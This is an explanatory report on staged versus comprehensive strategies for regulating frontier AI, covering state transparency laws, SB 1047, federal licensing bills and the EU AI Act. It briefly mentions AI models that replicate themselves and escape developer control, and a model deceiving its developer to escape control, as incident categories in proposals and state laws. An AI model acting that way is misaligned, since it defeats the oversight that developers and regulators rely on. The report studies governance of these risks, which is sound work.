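# Staged asks and comprehensive proposals in early campaigns to regulate technology

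## What are staged asks and comprehensive proposals?

People who want a government to regulate a new technology can start by asking for something limited, such as a duty to report accidents, and ask for more later. Or they can ask at once for a full regime, with binding standards, a regulator and the power to stop a product.

In December 2026, American lawmakers were trying both approaches on artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California's law was already in force. The other two were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois would not require safety plans until 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress had passed nothing comparable, but its members had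 made three proposals that went much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

All these measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually define them by the computing power used to train them, and the three states all set the threshold at $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger. But as Belfield explained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), a regulator can know it in advance, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training, or even after release.

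### The two strategies

A staged ask is a demand for a limited first measure, made in the expectation that stronger ones will follow. A campaigner who backs an incident-reporting bill as a first step towards licensing within five years is making a staged ask, but a trade association that backs the same bill and hopes for nothing further is not.

Belfield's paper describes such a path in detail. It starts from duties that governments had begun to place on developers by 2024, such as giving notice of a large training run and sharing the results of safety tests. The duty to give notice could become a duty to assess risks, possibly through outside auditors, and eventually a requirement to get approval before the run begins. Sharing test results could lead to testing by independent bodies, and then to a regulator deciding whether the company may release the model. Belfield expects the early structures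 to "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" for closing loopholes, and a staged strategy depends heavily on that political prediction.

Another argument for starting modestly is that lawmakers do not yet know enough about which rules will work. In *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. On this view, California's law is a "critical first step" because it produces the evidence that later laws will need. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

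A comprehensive proposal is a demand for a full regime at once, with binding standards, a regulator and the power to stop a product. Its supporters tend to doubt that information alone changes much. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and other organizations argued in a letter to the Senate that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). They asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits, and called this package the minimum they would expect of a federal law. Another group could see the same package as a full regime, so a campaign's label for its own demand is a poor guide to which strategy it is following.

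In this report, "comprehensive" refers to the powers a proposal would create. Many writers instead use the word for laws that cover every application of AI, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does. The Stimson Center's 2025 essay *AI Regulation* argues against waiting for a comprehensive American law mainly in this second sense, on the grounds that AI is too varied for a single statute and that Congress was unlikely to agree on one. That objection has little force against a bill to license a handful of frontier models, which would be comprehensive in its powers but narrow in its coverage. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "comprehensive", although none of them requires developers to obtain approval for anything.

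A staged ask also differs from a law with a phase-in, because the later duties in a staged ask need a new vote, which the campaign has to win. With a phase-in, the legislature votes once, and the later duties take effect unless it repeals them. For example, the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals in Congress, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately but delay most of its other provisions for 18 months.

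### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Campaigns choose from a fairly standard set of instruments, which differ in the information they give the government and in what they allow it to stop.

| Instrument | What the government learns | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Whatever the company chooses to share | Nothing |
| Publication of a safety plan | How the company intends to manage risks | Nothing in advance; it can punish silence or false statements |
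| Registration | Who is developing frontier models, and sometimes when and where | Unregistered activity, if the law penalizes it |
| Incident reporting | What has already gone wrong | Nothing, without some further power |
| Third-party audit | Whether the company complies, in an outsider's judgment | Nothing, unless the law attaches a consequence to failure |
| Binding standards | Whether a product meets a level that the government chose | Conduct below that level, usually through penalties or orders |
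| Licensing | Whatever an applicant must prove | Any activity or product that lacks approval |

Voluntary commitments are very easy for a government to obtain and just as easy for a company to drop. According to the Stimson Center essay, the Biden administration favored these commitments, and many companies backtracked on such measures after President Trump's second term began.

A duty to publish a safety plan prevents part of that retreat. Under the Illinois law, the plan must address ten topics, including the level of risk at which the company will act, how it reviews models before release, and how it protects model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The company still decides what to promise, but a materially false statement about its compliance becomes an offense, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The heavier duties apply only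 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the top penalty for one violation is less than 0.6% of a covered company's yearly revenue.

The simplest form of registration is a filing that identifies the company and its owners, which Illinois requires every year. If the developer must also announce a training run, the government learns of a model before it exists. Incident reporting tells the government about harm or near-harm after it happens. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty to report does not give the state power to take the model off the market.

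In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety practices. Some bills in Congress call this body an independent verification organization. The audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is a plan the company wrote, a clean audit shows that the company followed its plan, but the plan may have been poor.

Binding standards give that choice to the government. They can be specific, like a required result on a safety test, or very general. In September 2026, Senate negotiators considered a general standard, a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The same draft would have let the government block certain releases and let developers challenge those decisions in federal court.

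A power to block differs from licensing, which forbids an activity or product until a public authority approves it. Suppose an understaffed agency takes six months to examine a new model. The company can sell the model during those months if the agency only has a power to block, but has to wait if the law requires a license. Of the three proposals before Congress, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. That existing practice is de facto licensing, in which companies must in practice obtain government approval although no statute requires it.

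The stronger of these instruments do not always include the weaker ones. The revised FRONTIER Act, the third of the proposals, contains a power to block models but no binding federal safety standards. A licensing authority with few experts may also know less about a model than a good auditor.

### Where export controls fit

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or giving foreigners access to them, without a permit. This is as strict as licensing, but only for the transactions it covers. An official who reviews a shipment of AI chips learns who is buying them and where they are going, but may learn nothing about whether an American company is using the same kind of chips to train a dangerous model at home.

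Export controls with a narrow target can still have a large effect. In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down the AI developer Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Lieu called this an awkward use of the law and cited it as a reason for a dedicated statute. When a company serves one model to customers all over the world, a rule about foreign access can affect the whole product. Export controls therefore have no fixed place on the scale of instruments.

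### Several ways to be small

When campaigners say they are starting small, they may mean that the measure covers few firms. The Senate draft of September 2026 was small in this sense. It would have applied only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named just three American companies that have them: Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. For those three it was a severe proposal. (The talks had stalled by the end of the month, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).)

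A staged ask may start with light requirements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides has promoted, would direct a federal center to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. This tracking would leave companies free to keep developing that capability.

A measure can also be small because it is temporary. Legislators sometimes accept a rule with an expiry date that they would reject if it were permanent, and the rule may be strict while it lasts. Similarly, a measure can be limited to narrow circumstances. A House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

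Finally, a measure may be small because it needs no new law. Officials who act under existing legal authority do not have to assemble a majority in Congress, which can save a campaign more effort than anything else. The action against Anthropic's two models needed no new law, but it was small in almost no other way.

So a law can be narrow in scope and strict in effect. The reverse is also possible, as with the EU's AI Act, which covers every kind of AI application but applies its restrictive rules only to those that pose enough risk. This makes strategies harder to compare. If a light reporting rule for many companies leads to stronger laws, that is weak evidence about what a shutdown power over three of them would lead to, even though supporters might describe both as modest beginnings.

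### Ratchets, lock-in and preemption

An imaginary country with a drone problem can help define the argument's three main terms. Its parliament passes a law that requires drone manufacturers to report every crash and does nothing else.

In one version of the story, two years of reports trace most of the crashes to a single type of battery, and Parliament uses this new evidence to ban it. The office that collects the reports now has a staff and its findings have a public readership, so repeal would meet resistance. This is a ratchet effect, in which a first measure tends to make it easier to adopt stronger ones and harder to reverse course.

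In another version, the law is the same. When a safety group asks for a ban on the battery, ministers reply that parliament has already dealt with drones. Manufacturers have paid for their reporting systems and would rather keep the rules they know. Ten years later, the crash law is still the only one. This is lock-in, where a weak regime persists because its existence makes it harder to replace. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made this kind of accusation about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, arguing that the policy window was open and the bill "could slam it shut". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

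Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law. Suppose one province of the imaginary country already requires drone owners to carry insurance. If the national crash law adds that provinces may not regulate drones, the insurance rule no longer applies, even though the province never repealed it. Illinois has similarly barred its cities from regulating AI.

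A national law need not have this effect. If it is a floor, it sets a minimum and the province may keep its insurance rule or add others, whereas a ceiling bars the province from demanding more than the national law does. Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three proposals under consideration in December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws.

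Earlier drafts would have overridden state laws. Their supporters raised a serious concern that a company selling one product nationwide would otherwise face many sets of rules. The Office of Rep. Obernolte presented the July version of the FRONTIER Act as one clear, uniform standard in place of fifty. ARI objected to the timing because the override would have started immediately and never expired, while the private audit market meant to oversee companies would have taken years to build. A ceiling on state laws can also have a time limit, as in the House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

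The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling matters a great deal for a staged strategy, because a weak ceiling bars all fifty states from taking the next step until Congress acts again. Ordinary lock-in comes from habit and interest, and a determined majority in any one state can overcome it there.

### What there is to test

Passing a weak law first may change the chance that a strong one follows. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a strong law passes within ten years if a weak one passes first, and $p_0$ the chance if no weak law passes. A ratchet effect means that $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$, and lock-in means that $p_1$ is smaller. If they are equal, any value the weak law has comes from its own effects.

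We can observe only one of the two in any real country. Suppose strong laws followed 40% of weak ones. This would be evidence of a ratchet only if fewer than 40% of those places would have passed strong laws anyway. Illinois built its law on those of California and New York, as Dougherty (2026) reported, and added an annual outside audit that neither of them requires. The earlier laws may have made that addition easier, or growing alarm about AI might have been enough to pass an audit rule in Illinois without them. It is just as hard to interpret cases where no stronger law follows a weak one for a long time. The weak law may have blocked a stronger one or solved the problem, or there may never have been a majority for anything more.

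## What became of the first AI licensing proposals?

Between 2023 and 2025, executives, researchers and senators in the United States proposed several plans that would have required developers to get government permission to build or release a frontier model. None became law. The American bill that came closest, California's SB 1047, did not require a license, and the governor vetoed it. The European Union passed a comprehensive law, but the European Commission proposed postponing a large part of it before that part took effect.

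### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI at which Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would write if they were in charge. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed three measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it can replicate itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would also check compliance.

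Altman said that computing power would be the easiest way to decide who needed a license. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, and he did not think the models of 2023 required licensing. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". This was a softer proposal, because registration alone would not let an agency refuse anything.

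The idea had support in both parties. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license. The law firm Pillsbury listed him and three Democrats among the senators who backed a new agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead.

OpenAI later moved away from licensing. In May 2025, Altman told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. The company's June 2026 blueprint would put the duties in recent state laws into federal law, preempt the states and strengthen the government's AI testing center, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

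A more detailed proposal appeared two months after the 2023 hearing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a license to release a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They did not say which agency should issue the licenses. They thought that requiring licenses for the models of the time could be excessive, and they presented licensing as one option among several, to follow work on safety standards and reporting.

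In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for legislation. Companies would need a license for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). GPT-4 was already on sale, so the framework would have required a license for a product that Altman had meant to exempt. An independent oversight body would issue the licenses and could audit applicants, according to *Oversight of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but two years passed before the pair introduced a bill to control the release of frontier models.

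The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a full statute. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) would have required permits for advanced AI development, created a dedicated government office, and added emergency powers, monitoring of AI hardware and changes to civil liability. The draft had no sponsors in Congress when it came out, according to a news report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The group published a revised version in April 2025. It had also welcomed a bill from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues for a safety review office in the Commerce Department, but Romney left the Senate in January 2025.

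Blumenthal and Hawley finally introduced their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day, which would reach Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeated violation within three days.

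The bill stops short of licensing because its ban on release applies only to developers who don't take part in the program. A developer could hand over everything, receive an alarming report from the department and still release the model legally. Licensing would need another vote, because the bill only tells the Energy Secretary to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan recommending standards and licensing requirements. The bill is therefore a staged ask with an unusually strict first stage. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicted that the program was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort", but the latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced.

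### How a license would work

The proposals differ in detail, but a full licensing system of the kind that Anderljung and colleagues outlined would go roughly like this:

1. The law sets a threshold of computing power or ability, and any developer that expects to cross it must apply.
2. Before training, the developer shows that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks of the training run. If the regulator is satisfied, it grants a development license.
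3. During and after training, the developer and outside experts test the model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its developer and users intend.
4. The regulator compares the results with published standards and grants, limits or refuses a license to deploy the model.
5. After release, the developer repeats a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months. The regulator can tighten the conditions or revoke the license.

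The fourth step can have several outcomes. If a model shows no severe risk, the developer could release it without restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch the model closely for a period such as 12 months. A model that can help design both vaccines and dangerous pathogens might be available only to customers whose identity the developer has checked. The developer would have to withhold a model if nobody could reduce its severe risks with enough confidence.

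A license required only for deployment would not cover a model that is stolen before its release or that its developer uses internally for months without selling it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some other industries already need approval at the experimental stage. In the United States, for example, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly.

### The case for approval before release

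Most regulation punishes a company after it has broken a rule. This works well enough when the harm is small or repairable, and the threat of a fine makes companies careful. But a fine cannot undo a pandemic, and a regulator cannot recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that governments tend to act only after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. Aviation survived learning from disasters, but they doubt that society could survive learning the same way with an AI system more capable than people.

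A little arithmetic shows how much of the argument rests on irreversibility. Suppose a model has a chance $q$ of being dangerous, and would do harm $H$ if it stayed in use. Inspectors can detect the danger with probability $d$. With a licensing system they find it before release. With only a power to recall products they find it later, when a share $s$ of the harm has already happened. On average, licensing prevents $q\,d\,s\,H$ more harm than recall, so it is the better choice if

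$$q\,d\,s\,H > C,$$

where $C$ is the extra cost of making every model wait for approval.

For a model with public weights, $s$ is close to 1 because recall achieves almost nothing. But $s$ may be small for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers and gives poor financial advice, because a recall power would work nearly as well as licensing at a lower cost. The formula also shows that licensing brings only delay if the tests cannot find the danger.

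It may overstate the case for licensing in one respect, because $d$ may be higher after release, when millions of people have tried the model. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University called testing before release important but insufficient, and urged lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events. A licensing system could also require such reports.

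### Objections and replies

The value of $d$ is the weakest point in the case for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that no robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues noted that experts also disagreed about how to measure goals such as fairness, and that some goals conflict.

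Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, wanted developers to prove their case to qualified outside reviewers, as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration. The company must then find convincing evidence, but the reviewers still need a standard for rejecting a bad case. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments invest in standards and tests before they license anything. This is sensible, but it means that licensing can hardly be a government's first measure.

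Guha and colleagues also questioned whether licensing language models would do much against biological weapons. At the time, they could find information on Wikipedia similar to what the models provided, and they suggested that laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might be better points of control. They were comparing much weaker models than those of 2026, but it is still true that a model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to what people could already do.

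Many critics suspected that large companies wanted licensing for their own benefit. An agency that depends on a few developers for its expertise may come to share their views, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues suggested several safeguards, including independent experts and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. These would help, but an agency could adopt them all and still get most of its information from the companies it regulates. OpenAI's later retreat from licensing is only weak evidence against the idea that licensing simply benefited the leading firms, because a company's interests can change in two years.

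Licensing could also concentrate the market without regulatory capture, because a large company can absorb the cost of an application more easily than a small one. To address this, Altman proposed a high threshold that would exempt startups, individual researchers and open-source developers. Anderljung and colleagues added subsidies for smaller applicants. A high threshold protects small developers as long as they stay small, but it does less for a company about to become the fourth or fifth serious competitor at the frontier, whose entry would increase competition the most.

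It was also unclear whether a government could run the system. Guha and colleagues found no federal agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems, let alone license them. The 2025 Senate bill would have given the Energy Department 90 days to start its testing program and no new money. Supporters reply that governments should therefore build an agency, as they have for aircraft and medicines. The AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onward suggest this is possible. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged them remarkably effective at gathering expertise and thought campaigners should have concentrated on such institutions before demanding binding rules.

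American law adds other obstacles to licensing. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models in general, so a president cannot create the system without Congress.

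Even with a statute, the agency would have to write detailed rules. According to Mark and Scher, the first White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days, and the final review can take up to another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting drafting, and a complex rule can take longer. Developers might release a new generation of models in that time. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from some of these steps.

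The constitutional objection is that licensing may be a prior restraint, a government barrier to speech before it happens, which courts view with great suspicion. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but probably not model weights, which only instruct machines. The Supreme Court has settled neither question. If the First Amendment applies, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

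Mark and Scher believe a careful statute could meet these conditions. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors very strict limits on AI. The last condition, however, fits badly with the usual argument for licensing, that developers should have to prove their systems are safe. An agency will also struggle to state clear standards while experts disagree about the tests.

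### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 avoided many of these problems by leaving out the license. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final version covered models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

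The bill mainly required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms. Developers judged this risk themselves, without an official's approval, but the state's attorney general could take them to court. Legislators softened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

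The bill passed easily, though the assembly's vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The state senate approved the first version by 32 votes to 1 in May, the assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 in August, and the senate then agreed to the changes by 30 to 9.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after winning some of the amendments it had sought, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supporters included Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The concessions won over few critics. Leicht observed that academics who favored open-source AI and companies outside the leading group largely remained opposed. Some of the bill's supporters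 thought that opponents cared less about its terms than about what might follow, and wanted to stop regulation of AI models at the first attempt. If so, softening the bill could do little to reduce their opposition.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size, which could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions, regardless of whether a model would operate in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not reject state regulation, and wrote that California might well have to act without Congress.

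Meeting the first objection literally would have required a law that covered more models, which would have met even more resistance. That objection probably did not defeat SB 1047 on its own, because a year later Newsom signed California's lighter transparency law, which uses the same computing threshold. The National Law Review attributed the bill's defeat to concerns about innovation. Leicht argues more broadly that laws against future dangers impose burdens immediately, while their benefit is that a disaster does not happen. This makes them hard to defend, especially against well-organized opponents.

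### The EU's AI Act

The European Union passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act. It sets binding requirements, makes the European Commission's AI Office the regulator for the most capable models, and includes a power to order a model off the market. It does not require a license for frontier models. A developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but can release it without waiting for approval.

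The Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages over several years. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the original timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

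The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, affect most other companies. They were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI inside products like medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. Without those standards, companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had explained in detail how to do so. Critics of licensing had raised much the same problem about safety tests.

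Passing a full regime therefore did not end the dispute over it. Leicht had warned in December 2024 that the Act had used up a lot of political goodwill and was unpopular in the countries that mattered most to European AI. But the proposed delay left the main duties on frontier developers in place. The phase-in also meant that those who wanted delay had to win over the Parliament and the member states, whereas in California the supporters of SB 1047 had to start again after the veto.

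## What did starting with reporting rules lead to?

American regulation of frontier models began in October 2023 with a reporting requirement. The three state reporting laws came next, followed by the much stronger bills that were before Congress in December 2026. Much of the bills' wording came from the state laws, but the strongest powers they proposed had no equivalent in state law.

### The federal duty of 2023

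President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. This rule covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

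The reports went to officials and stayed confidential. The order gave the department no power to hold back a model, however alarming the report on it was. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. This ended the reporting duty after less than 15 months. Trump did not need a vote in Congress because Biden had created the duty by executive order.

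The order's computing threshold inspired the thresholds in later state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The government's AI Safety Institute also outlasted the order, under the new name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two of the federal proposals of 2026 would give it regulatory powers.

### Three state laws

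When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts to advise California on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, treated transparency as a precondition for studying the risks of frontier models. It recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections and testing by independent experts.

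Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned much of this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Unlike Biden's order, SB 53 made safety plans public, protected employees who report dangers and put the duties in a statute. It left out the independent testing. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. A developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

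New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025, before California finished. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its sponsors had already dropped an audit requirement after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendment, S.8828, rewrote the act to follow California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

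So SB 53, the first law to be signed, led New York to weaken a stronger bill and bring it closer to California's. This counts against a simple ratchet theory, but it may not show that SB 53 did any harm. Hochul might have vetoed the original bill, and SB 53 gave her and the legislature existing language they could agree on.

Illinois then went further than either. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains each failure and recommends improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state.

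| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE as passed, June 2025 | New York: RAISE as amended, 2026 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
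| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |

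Accounts of the New York law differ because the law was amended. Levi and colleagues describe the 2025 text, which has a cost test of $100 million and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the amended act, which defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as California's law, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

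Illinois also made its audits harder to undo. All three states would let a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of state rules. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal reporting law without such audits would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place, unless Congress expressly overrode them.

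Other states have continued to propose rules. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would require audits and a Massachusetts bill that would not, and neither had passed by June 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on December 7 California lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans. If it passes, California will have gone from requiring developers to publish plans to banning a kind of research in about two years. For now, the package shows only that SB 53 did not stop legislators from seeking more regulation.

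### What the state laws left undone

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, examined how companies were complying with California's law about five months after it took effect. He found that Elon Musk's company xAI had published a framework that described its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, even though Musk often speaks of AI as a threat to human existence. The framework covers the topics the law lists, so California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

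That is one company's plan, and Bullock considers those of xAI's competitors much more informative. Because the law requires all of them to publish, anyone can now see the difference. But the companies that wrote good plans may well have done so without a law, and several were already publishing them before 2026. The legal duty matters most for reluctant developers, and in xAI's case it produced very little.

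Audits were supposed to deal with this problem. Bullock doubts that the Illinois version will, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors would compete to be the least troublesome, and only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would deter a company from hiring a lenient one. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and does not explicitly authorize any state agency to write them. Bullock thinks the provisions are well designed for a state and attributes their weaknesses to the state's limited capacity. His prediction can't be tested until the first audits in 2028.

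Some developers also changed their minds. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency framework for legislators, which CSIS counts among the lightest of the nine it compares. Within about a year the company was publicly asking for a further step, telling WIRED in 2026 that transparency alone was no longer enough. A developer with a detailed safety plan has some commercial interest in tougher rules for rivals with thin ones, so the company's view is not disinterested.

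### How state wording reached Congress

In early 2026, the main federal proposals either set light requirements or aimed to block the state laws. President Trump had ordered a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March the White House recommended that Congress preempt them. Also in March, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that dealt only with transparency about how developers build and train their models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026).

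On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered topics ranging from school lessons to data center cooling. Its section on frontier models required safety plans, a report with each new model, and notice of serious incidents. Bullock found that some of these provisions came "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The draft also used California's deadlines for reporting incidents.

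The draft differed slightly from state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it left out one kind of incident they cover, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but that an incident could count before anyone was harmed. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a company that published its plan 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The Forum warns that this might still be more lenient than state laws, because they do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

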